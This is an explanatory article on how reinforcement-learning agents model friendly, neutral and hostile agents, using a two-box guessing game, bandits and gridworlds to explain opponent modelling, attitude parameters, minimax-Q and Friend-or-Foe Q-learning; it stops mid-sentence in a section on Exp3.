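# How reinforcement-learning agents model friendly and hostile agents, and how small gridworlds test it

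## What does it mean for a reinforcement-learning agent to model another agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Textbook methods mostly treat the agent as if it were alone in its world, but it often shares that world with others. Self-driving cars share the road with other drivers, and wildlife guards patrol against poachers who change their habits to stay unpredictable. Another party may help the agent, exploit it or ignore it, and what the agent should do depends on which.

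Opponent modelling is the attempt to have an agent make predictions about other agents from what it has observed of them. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) trace the name to early work on competitive games such as chess, but researchers also use it for modelling partners.

### A guessing game with two boxes

A small game illustrates most of the ideas. An agent faces two closed boxes, left and right. Another party, the placer, has already put a reward worth 1 in one box and left the other empty. The agent opens one box and keeps what it finds. The game repeats for hundreds of rounds.

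Suppose first that the placer tosses a biased coin and fills the left box 70% of the time. The game is then a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a single agent acting in a world. An MDP consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a rule for rewards. Here there is one state (two closed boxes) and there are two actions. A policy is the agent's rule, possibly random, for picking an action from what it observes. The policy "always left" earns 0.7 per round on average, while "left 70% of the time" earns only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

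The agent doesn't know the coin's bias, so it has to learn. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate Q of each action's value. In a game with one state and no later consequences, the update after opening box *a* and finding reward *r* is Q(*a*) ← (1 − α) Q(*a*) + α *r*, where the learning rate α is a small number such as 0.1. The two estimates eventually fluctuate around 0.7 and 0.3. This all depends on the assumption that an MDP is stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) put this assumption at the centre of *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*.

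### When the placer learns too

If a foe replaces the coin, it fills whichever box it expects the agent to leave shut. The agent estimates the left box at 0.7 and the right at 0.3, so it opens left. The foe learns to expect this and puts the reward in the right box. With a learning rate of 0.1, each empty box cuts the estimate for left by a tenth, so the agent opens nine empty boxes in a row before that estimate drops below 0.3 and it tries the right box. It finds rewards there until the foe learns to predict the switch, and then it starts losing again. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but the value of opening left changes because the agent acts on its estimate. A friend fills the box it expects the agent to open, so the more often the agent opens left, the more opening left is worth.

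This is called non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem, and it can be modeled with a stochastic game, which *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes is also called a Markov game. A stochastic game keeps the states of an MDP but gives every player its own actions and rewards, and the next state depends on what all the players do together. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) describes two special cases: a stochastic game with one player is an MDP, and one with a single state is a matrix game, a table of payoffs for each combination of moves. In the two-box game, which is a matrix game, the agent earns 1 when it opens the box the placer filled. A friend gains when the boxes match, a foe gains when they don't, and a neutral placer has no stake in either outcome.

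Seen from the position of one agent *i*, the other players are part of the scenery, and the scenery's rules are

T_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i | s) · T(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i),

where T is the true transition rule, π_−i is the joint policy of the others, and the sum runs over everything the others might do. T never changes. When the others learn, π_−i changes, and T_i changes with it. The agent can respond by trying to learn the others' policies, or it can treat them as unexplained noise and carry on with single-agent methods, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes. In the two-box game the noise boils down to a single number, the probability *q* that the placer fills the left box.

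If the opponent's policy *q* is stationary, the game reduces to an MDP and standard Q-learning suffices, according to *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The paper adds that fixed opponents are often unrealistic, since players of strategy games may disguise their plans early on and turn defensive once they are ahead.

A fixed rule can still respond to what the agent does. Suppose a placer always fills the box the agent opened last time. To an agent without memory, the environment seems to change even though the placer's rule stays the same. An agent that includes its own last choice in the state faces a two-state MDP with an easy solution, which is to keep opening the same box. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) reports the same effect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players choose to cooperate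 or defect and each does better in any single round by defecting. Against tit-for-tat, the fixed rule of copying the other player's last move, the paper's learner learned to cooperate when it could remember the previous move, but without memory its play led to mutual defection.

Even if the placer learns, the environment can still follow constant rules. If a set formula turns the agent's past choices into the placer's prediction, then the boxes and the prediction together form a stationary system, and the agent's only difficulty is that it cannot see the prediction. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) classifies its own version of the two-box game this way, as an MDP with part of the state hidden. So whether a world counts as stationary depends partly on what the agent can observe and remember. A reactive environment differs in that its behaviour depends on the agent's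 strategy and not just on its current action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the "subjective environment" that one agent faces as dependent on that agent's own policy, because the other players may respond to it. An attitude parameter can put friendly, neutral and hostile reactions on one scale, where the sign indicates help or harm and the size indicates the strength of the reaction.

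### Predicting the next action

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about some property of that agent. The most obvious property to predict is the next action, and the classic method is fictitious play, which dates from a 1951 paper by Brown. A player counts how often the other has made each move, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and plays a best response, the strategy that earns most against that behaviour. If the agent thinks the placer will fill the left box with probability *q*, opening left earns *q* on average and opening right earns 1 − *q*, so the best response is to open the box more likely to be full. The placer can likewise predict which box the agent will open. If it predicts left, a friend's best response is to fill the left box and a foe's is to fill the right.

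Plain counting gives the first round as much weight as the thousandth, which suits a player that never changes. The placer instead uses exponential smoothing, which gives older rounds less weight. It keeps an estimate *p* of the probability that the agent will open left, and after every round sets *p* ← *w p* + (1 − *w*) *x*, where *x* is 1 if the agent opened left and 0 if it opened right. The weight *w* is between 0 and 1, and a smaller *w* makes older rounds lose weight faster. Gallego and colleagues write the placer's rule in this form, and their own learner similarly multiplies its old counts by a factor below 1 before adding the new observation.

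The methods can give different results after three rounds, for example when *p* starts at 0.5, *w* is 0.5, and the agent opens left, left, right.

| Round | Agent opens | Share of left so far (counting) | Estimate *p* (smoothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | left | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| 3 | right | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Both methods predict left for rounds 2 and 3. A foe therefore fills the right box both times, and the agent loses round 2 and wins round 3. With a friend, the results are reversed. For round 4, a foe that counts still predicts left and fills the right box, while a foe that smooths now predicts right and fills the left box.

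Both methods assume that the other player acts according to a single set of odds that stays constant or drifts slowly. When that assumption is false, the response they select may not be a best response. An agent can address this by keeping separate counts for separate situations. Against the placer that copies the agent's last choice, the agent learns little from overall frequencies, but it can find the rule within a few rounds if it sorts its counts by its own last choice. However, the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of past rounds the agent sorts by. Each round of the two-box game can go four ways (two choices, two placements), so an agent that sorts by the last ten rounds needs 4^10 tables, just over a million, and most of them will stay empty.

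### Goals, types and learning rules

A forecast of another agent's next action does not include the goal behind it. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, predict goals instead. Two agents with limited vision compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid, and a neural network turns one agent's observations into a heatmap showing the probability that the rival is heading to each cell. The training labels come from the record of each finished game, which shows which food the rival reached. These predictions are useful for planning several moves ahead but less precise about the next step, because many paths lead to the same food. In the two-box game, the placer's goal depends only on whether it gains or loses when the agent finds the reward. Two foes can share that goal and still fill different boxes, as the counting foe and the smoothing foe did in round 4.

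An agent can also predict another agent's type by choosing from a list of candidates it already has. Suppose the candidates are friend, neutral and foe, each with a starting probability of one third. The friend puts the reward in the box the agent has opened more often with probability 0.9, the neutral placer with probability 0.5 and the foe with probability 0.1. The agent has mostly opened the left box, and the reward appears there. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how well that type predicted the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives 0.60 for friend, 0.33 for neutral and 0.07 for foe. After a second reward on the left, the probabilities are 0.76, 0.23 and 0.01. Reasoning about types is attractive mainly because it is fast, and here two observations nearly rule out the foe. Its weakness, as Albrecht and Stone stress, is that the probabilities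 only rank the candidates against one another, so they cannot show that the true type is missing from the list.

How the other agent learns is probably the hardest thing to predict. An agent that models this correctly can work out how its present choice will affect the other's future behaviour. For example, an agent that knows the smoothing foe's formula can compute *p* for itself, open the box the foe considers unlikely, and win every round after the first. Alternating between left and right achieves this if the foe's estimate starts even, because each opening pushes *p* past one half and the foe then fills the other box, whatever the value of *w*. The problem becomes more complicated when the other player also models the agent, since each may then reason about the other's reasoning without end. Level-k reasoning stops this regress by assuming that the other player reasons exactly one level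 below oneself, down to a level-0 player that does not reason about others.

According to *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), researchers have usually had to hand-code assumptions about how the other agent learns. Some methods calculate how the agent's behaviour will change the opponent's next learning update, which requires knowing the opponent's learning rule. Others have one agent learn slowly while it observes the other learning quickly.

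### Explicit and implicit models

The models so far have all been explicit, meaning they produce an output that someone can read, such as a frequency, a heatmap, or a probability for "foe". In an implicit model, information about the other player is somewhere in the computation that picks actions, and it shows only in what the agent does.

Weis and colleagues offer a recent case that is mostly of this kind. They trained sequence models, networks that read the full history of an episode, on 100-round games of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Half the episodes were against another learner, and half were against fixed players with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The network never received a label identifying its opponent. Even when trained only against the fixed players, it moved to the best response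 for each particular player within a single episode. Its weights do not change during an episode, so it can distinguish opponents only by processing the history. The case does not fit completely because one of the paper's two training methods has the network predict the whole stream of actions, observations and rewards, including the other player's moves. The second method is model-free, meaning it trains no such predictor, and it gave similar results.

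Explicit models are practical because a designer can inspect them and attach them to a different planner. Petran and Edelkamp could also blank out the heatmap after training and measure how much their agent relied on it. That experiment has no simple counterpart when the information is spread through a network. The argument for merging prediction with planning is that each may help the other, and that nobody has to decide in advance which property of the opponent matters.

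### Two problems of identification

If an agent always opens the left box and always finds the reward there, it cannot tell whether the placer is a friend following its habits or a stubborn placer that fills the left box every round regardless. The type-based calculation above would drift towards "friend" in both cases. Adding the stubborn placer to the list of types would not help if the friend on the list always fills the favoured box, rather than 90% of the time, because both types would then produce the same observations for as long as the agent keeps opening left. To find out whether the placer is reacting to it, the agent has to open right for a while and watch whether the reward follows. The agent loses reward by doing this, and if the placer is a friend, it also disrupts the friend's predictions, which had been helping it find the reward.

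The person who evaluates the agent has a similar problem, because even a perfect score cannot by itself establish that the agent has learned an opponent model. An agent that tracks the smoothing foe's estimate and plays against it wins every round after the first, but so does a program that alternates between the boxes with no model of anything.

In a complex environment, these ambiguities would be hard to separate from ordinary failures of vision, memory or exploration, which is the reason to study them in gridworlds, small boards of cells on which an agent moves one step at a time. Leike and colleagues, whose friend-or-foe rooms put the two-box game on a grid with a friendly, a hostile or a random placer, argue that this simplicity makes the learning problem easy and limits confounding factors. It also makes experiments easier to repeat. Leike and colleagues regard the environments as minimal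 safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves in them is unlikely to behave well somewhere harder. That seems right, but passing these checks is much weaker evidence that an algorithm is safe than failing them is that it is unsafe.

The other attraction is that an evaluator can work out the best play and compare the agent's behaviour with it. With a friend, the agent should pick a box and stick to it, and with a random placer it should find the better box. With a foe, Leike and colleagues say that the agent must randomise. Opening each box half the time guarantees an average of one half against any foe, but alternating between the boxes earns nearly twice that against a foe that follows the smoothing rule. Which of the two counts as best play depends on whether the agent must be safe against every possible foe or only has to beat this particular one.

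## How can "friendly" and "hostile" be defined for an environment that reacts?

Game theory gives "adversary" a clear meaning in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In these games, expecting an opponent to minimise your payoff just means expecting it to pursue its own interest. Most games are not zero-sum. When two drivers choose routes through a town, for example, a good trip for one isn't a bad trip for the other. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, point out that the players' payoffs in such games need not be related, so it is far less obvious when to call a player's behaviour adversarial. "Indifferent" and "friendly" are just as hard to define.

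They define "friendly" and "hostile" by what happens to the agent's reward when the agent becomes predictable, not by the other party's payoff. They illustrate this with two-armed bandits, which are named after slot machines and work like the two-box game, with arms to pull instead of boxes to open.

Suppose one player tosses a fair coin to choose an arm before each of 1,000 pulls, while another pulls the left arm 500 times and then the right arm 500 times. Both use each arm about half the time, so a bandit with fixed odds pays them the same on average. If the predictable player earns more than the coin-tosser, the bandit is reacting in that player's favour; if less, it is exploiting the predictability. The size of the gap shows how strongly the bandit reacts.

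### Putting a price on reacting

Ortega and Legg turn this into a one-shot game, meaning that each side chooses a strategy once. Each side also has a default strategy, which it plays when it knows nothing about the other, and it pays a cost for moving away from that default. Let A(x) be the probability that the agent takes action x and E(z) the probability that the environment takes action z, with A₀ and E₀ as the defaults. U(x, z) is the agent's payoff. The objective is

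J = Σ A(x) E(z) U(x, z) − (1/α) KL(A ‖ A₀) − (1/β) KL(E ‖ E₀).

The first term is the agent's expected payoff. The other two are penalties for deviating from a default strategy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(E ‖ E₀) = Σ E(z) log(E(z)/E₀(z)). The divergence is zero when the strategy equals the default and grows as they become more different. The agent always tries to make J large, and α, which is zero or positive, determines how freely it can deviate from its default.

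β is the attitude parameter. When β is positive, the environment also tries to make J large, so it is a friend. When β is negative, the environment tries to make J small, so it is a foe. The deviation term then adds to J, which means that a foe pays for moving too. When β is close to zero, moving costs so much that the environment stays at its default. As β grows in either direction, moving gets cheaper and the reaction gets stronger.

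Physicists would call α and β inverse temperatures. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes an inverse temperature as an exchange rate between units of information and units of utility. Ortega and Legg interpret their parameters similarly. They picture a reactive environment as having privileged information about the agent's strategy, gained from past experience or by "spying". The size of β controls how much of that information the environment can use.

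For a given strategy of the other side, the choices that optimise J are

E(z) ∝ E₀(z) exp(β Σ A(x) U(x, z)) and A(x) ∝ A₀(x) exp(α Σ E(z) U(x, z)),

where each sum runs over the other side's actions and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. These are best responses with the cost of deviating included. An ordinary best response puts everything on the better option, and the formulas approach that as α or β becomes very large.

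### Four bandits with the same default

In Ortega and Legg's first experiment, every bandit by default places the reward on the left arm with probability 0.4 and on the right with 0.6. The payoffs are the same as in the two-box game. Ortega and Legg set α to zero, which holds the agent's strategy fixed so that only the bandit reacts.

In the block where the player is certain to pull left, a reward on the left is worth 1 to the player and a reward on the right is worth 0. For the friendly bandit, with β = 1, the formula multiplies the left default by e¹ and the right default by e⁰, giving 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the bandit rewards the left arm with probability 1.087 / 1.687 = 0.644. In the other block, the same calculation gives the right arm a probability of 1.631 / 2.031 = 0.803. The player averages 0.72 over the two blocks.

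The friend could have helped more by always rewarding the left arm in the first block, but the penalty for departing from the default would have exceeded the benefit. Staying at the default gives J = 0.4. Always rewarding the left arm gives a payoff of 1 with a penalty of 0.916, so J is 0.084. Rewarding it with probability 0.644 gives a lower payoff, but the penalty is 0.121 and J reaches 0.523.

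The formula gives these average rewards for the four bandits:

| Bandit | β | Left block | Right block | Both blocks | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The coin-tosser, which pulls each arm half the time, earns an average of 0.5 from every bandit. Both placements give it the same expected reward, so the bandit has no reason to leave its default. Randomising evenly therefore protects the agent from a foe, but it also forgoes a friend's help and keeps the agent from learning which of the two it is facing.

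The blocks produce these results only because the bandit predicts each pull. A bandit that had only the overall frequencies would treat the two players alike, since each pulls left half the time. Alternating between the arms is equally predictable and would also earn 0.13 from the very adversarial bandit. The smoothing foe loses to alternation because it has only a running average. How much an environment can exploit an agent thus depends on both the environment's attitude and its information about the agent.

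### When both sides react

If the agent can react as well, the natural solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is the best response to the other. Ortega and Legg prove that one always exists. Together, the two best-response formulas continuously map each pair of strategies to a pair of strategies, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem at least one pair maps to itself. For a foe, the minimax theorem also applies, so J has the same value whether the agent or the environment optimises first. Ortega and Legg note that their equilibrium is closely related to quantal response equilibrium, an older concept in which players favour better options without choosing them every time.

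The two-armed example can be solved by hand for an agent with very large α. Against a foe with β = −1, the agent pulls left 30% of the time and right 70%. The foe then moves from its default to an even split, so the agent can't gain by switching and earns 0.5. But against a foe weaker than about β = −0.41, the agent should always pull right, because the default's tilt towards the right arm outweighs the foe's reaction. So an agent that knows only that β is negative can't tell whether to randomise.

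If the foe spies on the agent's strategy, the agent can also do slightly better than the equilibrium in this example. It would earn 0.51 by pulling left 40% of the time against β = −1. In an equilibrium, each side takes the other's strategy as given, whereas an agent that expects to be spied on can plan for the reaction. Assuming that the environment reacts to the agent's strategy is therefore different from assuming that the two strategies are in equilibrium.

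A game with a friend can have several equilibria. At β = 1, both sides can settle on the right arm, where the agent earns 0.80, or on the left arm, where it earns 0.64. Once both are on the left, neither gains by switching alone. The existence proof guarantees only that some equilibrium exists, so a cooperative pair may end up in the worse one.

Computing an equilibrium takes some care. If the agent in the example jumps to its best response every time, it pulls right, the foe with β = −1 raises the left arm's chance to 64%, the agent jumps left, the foe cuts that chance to 20%, and the cycle starts again. Ortega and Legg also found ordinary gradient methods numerically brittle, especially with α and β near zero. Their algorithm instead keeps a score L for each action, starts it at the logarithm of the default probability, and moves it a small fraction η of the way towards the best response:

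L(x) ← (1 − η) L(x) + η [log A₀(x) + α Σ E(z) U(x, z)].

Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them gives the agent's new strategy. The environment then responds to that strategy with the same kind of update, using β, and the process repeats until the strategies stop changing. The update is exponential smoothing again, applied to log-probabilities. The result can be checked because, at equilibrium, α times an action's expected payoff, minus log(A(x)/A₀(x)), is the same for every action the agent uses, and the corresponding quantity is equal across the environment's actions.

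### How attitude changes the best choice

A second experiment, with four arms instead of two, shows that a friend can change which option is best as well as make a good option better. Ortega and Legg gave an agent with α = 30 four arms whose payoffs followed truncated and discretized Gaussian distributions. The average payoffs rose in equal steps from −0.2 to 0.2 while the standard deviations fell from 2 to 1, so the arm with the highest average also varied the least. They computed the equilibrium for values of β from −3 to 3.

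When β was near zero, the agent mostly pulled the arm with the highest average. Against foes it spread its pulls over several arms, since a foe reduces the payoff of whichever arm the agent favours. With friends it committed to one arm, but as β grew it chose an arm with a lower average and a higher variance.

This is because the penalty for shifting a distribution is smaller when the distribution is more variable. For an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the penalty for shifting the average by d is d²/(2σ²), so the penalty at σ = 2 is a quarter of the penalty at σ = 1. Without the truncation, a friend with β = 0.5 would raise the steadiest arm's average from 0.2 to 0.7 and the most variable arm's from −0.2 to 1.8. An agent that mistook this friend for a neutral bandit would choose the steadiest arm and miss most of the available help. This supports Ortega and Legg's claim that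 an agent that fails to distinguish finely between attitudes loses reward even when the environment is friendly.

The 2018 model builds on an idea from earlier work. *Reactive bandits with attitude* (Ortega, Kim and Lee, 2015) used one continuous parameter to cover fixed, cooperative and fully adversarial bandits with any number of arms. It solved the Gaussian case exactly and showed that in the fully adversarial limit the agent's best strategy is the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. The 2018 model extends this from Gaussian rewards to any finite table of payoffs. A poster for the 2015 paper reports that the best arm in the friendly limit is the one with the highest variance. It also reports that UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that gives a bonus to arms it has rarely tried, did not converge to the best mix of arms.

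The last experiment in the 2018 paper replaces the arms with a classification task. The agent chooses a straight-line rule for dividing 25 points into two classes, the environment chooses the true labels, and the payoff is the number of points the agent classifies correctly. When the agent's trained rule stayed fixed, a foe with β = −0.1 changed labels near the dividing line, and a foe with β = −1 flipped nearly all of them. An agent that could react to the stronger foe did much better by slightly randomising its rule. With a friend at β = 1, both sides settled on a sharp division and agreed on almost every label.

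These results are equilibria computed for small games in which the payoffs, defaults and attitudes are all known. They show the best strategies under the definition, but no agent had to discover an environment's attitude while playing. β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the payoffs. At β = −1, the predictable player gets 0.28 out of a possible 1 in the bandit game, but the environment sabotages the player almost completely when the payoff can reach 25. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on the environment's response as multiplying β by ten, so comparing attitudes across tasks requires a common payoff scale.

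### Defaults and motives

The definition measures a reaction as a departure from the default strategy, so applying it requires knowing the default. Without that, a friend can't be distinguished from a placer that favors one arm regardless of what the agent does. If an agent always pulls left and finds the reward there 90% of the time, β is about 2.2 when the bandit's default is an even split, but zero when its default is to reward the left arm 90% of the time. Ortega and Legg suggest estimating the default and β together from past interactions, but they acknowledge that this gives up the one-shot setting and needs further assumptions, such as stationarity.

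A more basic objection is that the definition equates hostility with lowering the agent's payoff. For example, a driver who dislikes traffic, and has no interest in the agent's success, might take whichever of two roads the agent is less likely to use. If the agent also wants an empty road, the driver's reaction raises the agent's payoff and β is positive. If the agent is selling something and needs company on the road, the same reaction lowers the agent's payoff, and β has the same size but is negative.

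Damer and Gini (2011), in *Friend or Foe?*, define attitude by motive instead. A player multiplies the other's payoff by its attitude A, a number between −1 and 1, and adds the result to its own payoff. It then plays an equilibrium of the game with these modified payoffs. At A = 1 it values the other's payoff as much as its own, at 0 it is indifferent to the other's payoff, and at −1 it cares only about how well it does compared with the other. The driver has an attitude of 0 in both versions of the road example, since it considers only its own journey. Damer explains in *Identifying and Responding to Cooperative Actions in General-sum Normal Form Games* (2017) that a negative attitude produces strategies in which a player harms itself to harm the other.

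Unlike β, this separates self-interest from hostility, but the separation disappears in a zero-sum game. There, the other's payoff is always the negative of the player's own payoff P, so the modified payoff is P − A × P, or (1 − A)P. An attitude of 0 gives P and an attitude of −1 gives 2P. Both lead to the same choices, which is why the distinction was never necessary in zero-sum theory.

Damer and Gini's agent has to know what the other player stands to gain. In their experiments, it sees the full table of payoffs before every game and assumes that the other player plays an equilibrium of the modified game. An agent in a gridworld usually sees only its own rewards. Ortega and Legg's definition needs less information about the other party, and it also applies where there are no motives. In one of their examples, an agent trained in a simulator might prepare for the real world by assuming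 that the simulator's errors will turn out in the most damaging way. Those errors have no payoffs to put in Damer and Gini's formula. The effect on the agent's own payoff probably matters most for deciding what to do next, but the agent needs to know the driver's motive to predict what the driver will do when the agent's errand changes.

Other definitions by effect are looser. *A Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) calls a second agent an adversary if its presence raises the first agent's needs, friendly if it lowers them and neutral if it doesn't change them. A broken-down robot blocking a corridor would be an adversary under this definition, but would have β = 0 under Ortega and Legg's, because it stays where it is whatever strategy the agent adopts.

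### From one choice to many

For gridworlds, the most important limitation of this model is that it covers only one-shot games, because each move in a gridworld affects later options. Ortega and Legg leave sequential games to future work, but a closely related model already covered them. *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar, 2018), posted earlier the same year, presents a model for making computer opponents that are neither unbeatable nor dull. It uses nearly the same objective but adds up the rewards and the penalties for deviation over time, with later steps counting for less. The opponent's β works as it does in Ortega and Legg's model, and its default is uniform.

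An experiment tested this on a 5 × 6 grid. The player earned 1 for picking up an object and lost 0.02 per move, and the two agents could block each other. The player's β was fixed at 20, while the opponent's varied from −20 to 20 in steps of five. The player earned a lot with helpers and little against strong foes, while weaker foes made mistakes that let it through. The same pattern appeared in the video game Pong, where a player facing an opponent with β = −50 lost more points than it won.

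Their method rates each action as if the opponent could see it and reply, which gives a foe more power than knowing the agent's strategy would. To judge an action x, the agent computes (1/β) log Σ E₀(z) exp(β Q(x, z)), where Q(x, z) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For a very negative β, this comes close to the worst outcome any reply could produce. In the two-box game, opening either box then has a value near zero, although choosing by coin toss guarantees an average of one half. The grid and Pong results show that β works as a difficulty setting, but they don't establish that the sequential formula measures the same thing as the one-shot definition.

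Other sequential work addresses parts of the problem. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) had earlier applied such costs to a single planner unsure of how its world works, with robust planning as a limiting case. Two later papers consider opponents but not friends. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020) gives each player an inverse temperature but keeps their interests opposed. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows that an agent penalised for straying from a reference policy is in effect hedging against an imagined adversary that can lower the rewards of favoured actions if it raises the rewards of others.

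*Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a different kind of foe, whose policy is a compromise between pursuing its own aim and imitating a neutral party. It may hold back to avoid being recognised. With a single β, the agent could easily mistake that restraint for a weak reaction.

*Variational Stochastic Games* (Zhao and Zhang, 2024) lets each agent have its own reward over a sequence of moves, whether the agents' interests agree, conflict or do some of each. Each agent also models the others' policies. In this framework, the driver who avoids traffic would have the same reward function whatever the agent's errand. The framework has no attitude parameter, so deciding whether the driver is a friend would still require a separate definition.

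## Can an agent do well without working out whom it faces?

Working out another party's attitude takes time, and the agent loses reward while it experiments. The agent could skip this step if a designer specified the attitude or the algorithm assumed one. It could also use an algorithm with a guarantee that covers every possible placement of rewards. In the two-box game, both approaches do well with some placers, but neither does well with all of them.

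### Assuming a foe

In an MDP, at least one policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. With an opponent, there is usually no such policy, because how well a policy does depends on the opponent. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore judges each policy by how it does against the opponent that is worst for it. His algorithm, minimax-Q, learns the best policy by this standard in two-player zero-sum stochastic games.

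Unlike ordinary Q-learning, minimax-Q stores a separate value Q(s, a, o) for each action o of the opponent, so the agent has to observe what the opponent did. When the agent receives reward r and moves from state s to s′, it updates

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [r + γ V(s′)],

where α is the learning rate and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is

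V(s) = max_π min_o Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o).

The sum is over the agent's actions, and π gives the probability that it picks each one. The agent chooses π to maximize its payoff against the most damaging reply.

In the two-box game the agent can infer o, since an empty box means the reward was in the other. In a single round, Q is 1 if the agent opens the box that was filled and 0 if it opens the other. If the agent opens left with probability p, it earns p on average when the foe fills the left box and 1 − p when the foe fills the right. The smaller of these is largest at p = 0.5, so V is 0.5 and the agent opens each box with equal probability.

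Littman tested minimax-Q on a 4 × 5 grid where two players try to carry a ball into a goal. A player that tries to step onto the other's square loses the ball, so a defender can stop any attacker whose next move it can predict. He trained minimax-Q and ordinary Q-learning for a million steps each, once against a random player and once against a copy that was also learning. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers, while the minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5%. A fully converged minimax-Q policy would have won half its games. Littman calls the better one beatable "but only barely so", which seems too generous because it lost 62.5% of its games.

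The same experiment gives a rough measure of how much this caution slows an agent down. Over 100,000 steps against the random player, the Q-learning policy trained on that player won about 11,200 games, and the minimax-Q policy trained on it won about 6,500. Both won over 99% of the games they completed, but the minimax-Q policy completed fewer, since it guarded against a worst-case opponent while playing a random one.

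### Choosing between two labels

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, adds a formula for friends. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the result as two algorithms that share a Q table but value states differently. Foe-Q uses the minimax formula above. Friend-Q uses

V(s) = max_{a, o} Q(s, a, o),

which assumes that the other player will choose whatever suits the agent best. In the two-box game this is 1, because the friend will fill the box the agent opens.

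Suppose that Friend-Q always opens the left box, since it rates both boxes equally and has to break the tie somehow. Suppose also that the friend and the foe predict the agent from its past choices. Apart from the first few rounds, the average rewards are:

| Placer | Agent assumes a friend | Agent assumes a foe |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 1 | 0.5 |
| Foe | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neutral, fills left 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.5 |

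Mistaking a friend for a foe, or a foe for a friend, lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 per round. If the placer is certain to be either a friend or a foe, the agent should assume a friend when the chance of a friend is above one half, although only the foe label protects it from earning nothing. Friend-Q earned 0.7 with the neutral placer by luck. It maximises over the placer's action as well as its own, so it ignores how often each box is full, and it would have earned 0.3 had it broken the tie the other way.

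Experience doesn't correct a wrong label. When Friend-Q faces a foe, it correctly learns that opening left yields 0 when the reward is on the right. But it still assigns a value of 1 to opening left when the reward is on the left, and its formula keeps selecting that case however rarely it occurs. An agent can also fail with a correct label. If it and a friendly placer both run Friend-Q but break the tie differently, the agent opens left and the placer fills right indefinitely, each expecting the other to match. Shoham and colleagues argue more generally that players with several equally good equilibria need some outside means of coordinating, which raises the question of why they should use learning to coordinate at all.

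The convergence results are strongest for foes. In any zero-sum game, minimax-Q converges to the correct Q-values if the agent keeps trying every combination of actions and its learning rate shrinks suitably. For other games, *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) assumes that the players will settle on mutual best responses, a Nash equilibrium, and uses its payoff as V. The convergence proof requires the games that the Q-values define during learning to have either a joint action that is best for everyone, which is the friend case, or a saddle point (an equilibrium where no player suffers if the others deviate), which is the foe case.

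Shoham and colleagues object that these conditions must hold for every intermediate set of Q-values, which they consider extremely unlikely for most games and hard to check in advance. Hu and Wellman's own experiments weaken this objection a little, since learning converged consistently in one of their two grid games even though the game violated the conditions. But convergence doesn't help an agent decide whether to label the other agent a friend or a foe. Neither Friend-Q nor Foe-Q chooses the label, so a designer who knows the game has to supply it. Knowing the payoffs may not be enough. A neutral placer's own payoff never changes, so "both left" is trivially best for everyone and the game satisfies the friend condition. Friend-Q then estimates a payoff of 1 per round, even though the placer is tossing a coin.

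### A guarantee for any sequence of rewards

An agent can also make no assumption about the placer. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) gives each arm of a bandit an arbitrary list of rewards, one per round, which an adversary may have written in advance. It measures the agent by its regret, the total reward of the best single arm minus the total reward the agent earned. An agent that doesn't randomise can't keep its regret low. If the arms are two boxes, an adversary can work out which box the agent will open in each round and put the reward in the other. The agent then earns nothing, although at least one of the boxes is full in at least half the rounds.

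Their algorithm, Exp3, gives each of K arms a weight w that starts at 1. In every round it picks arm i with probability

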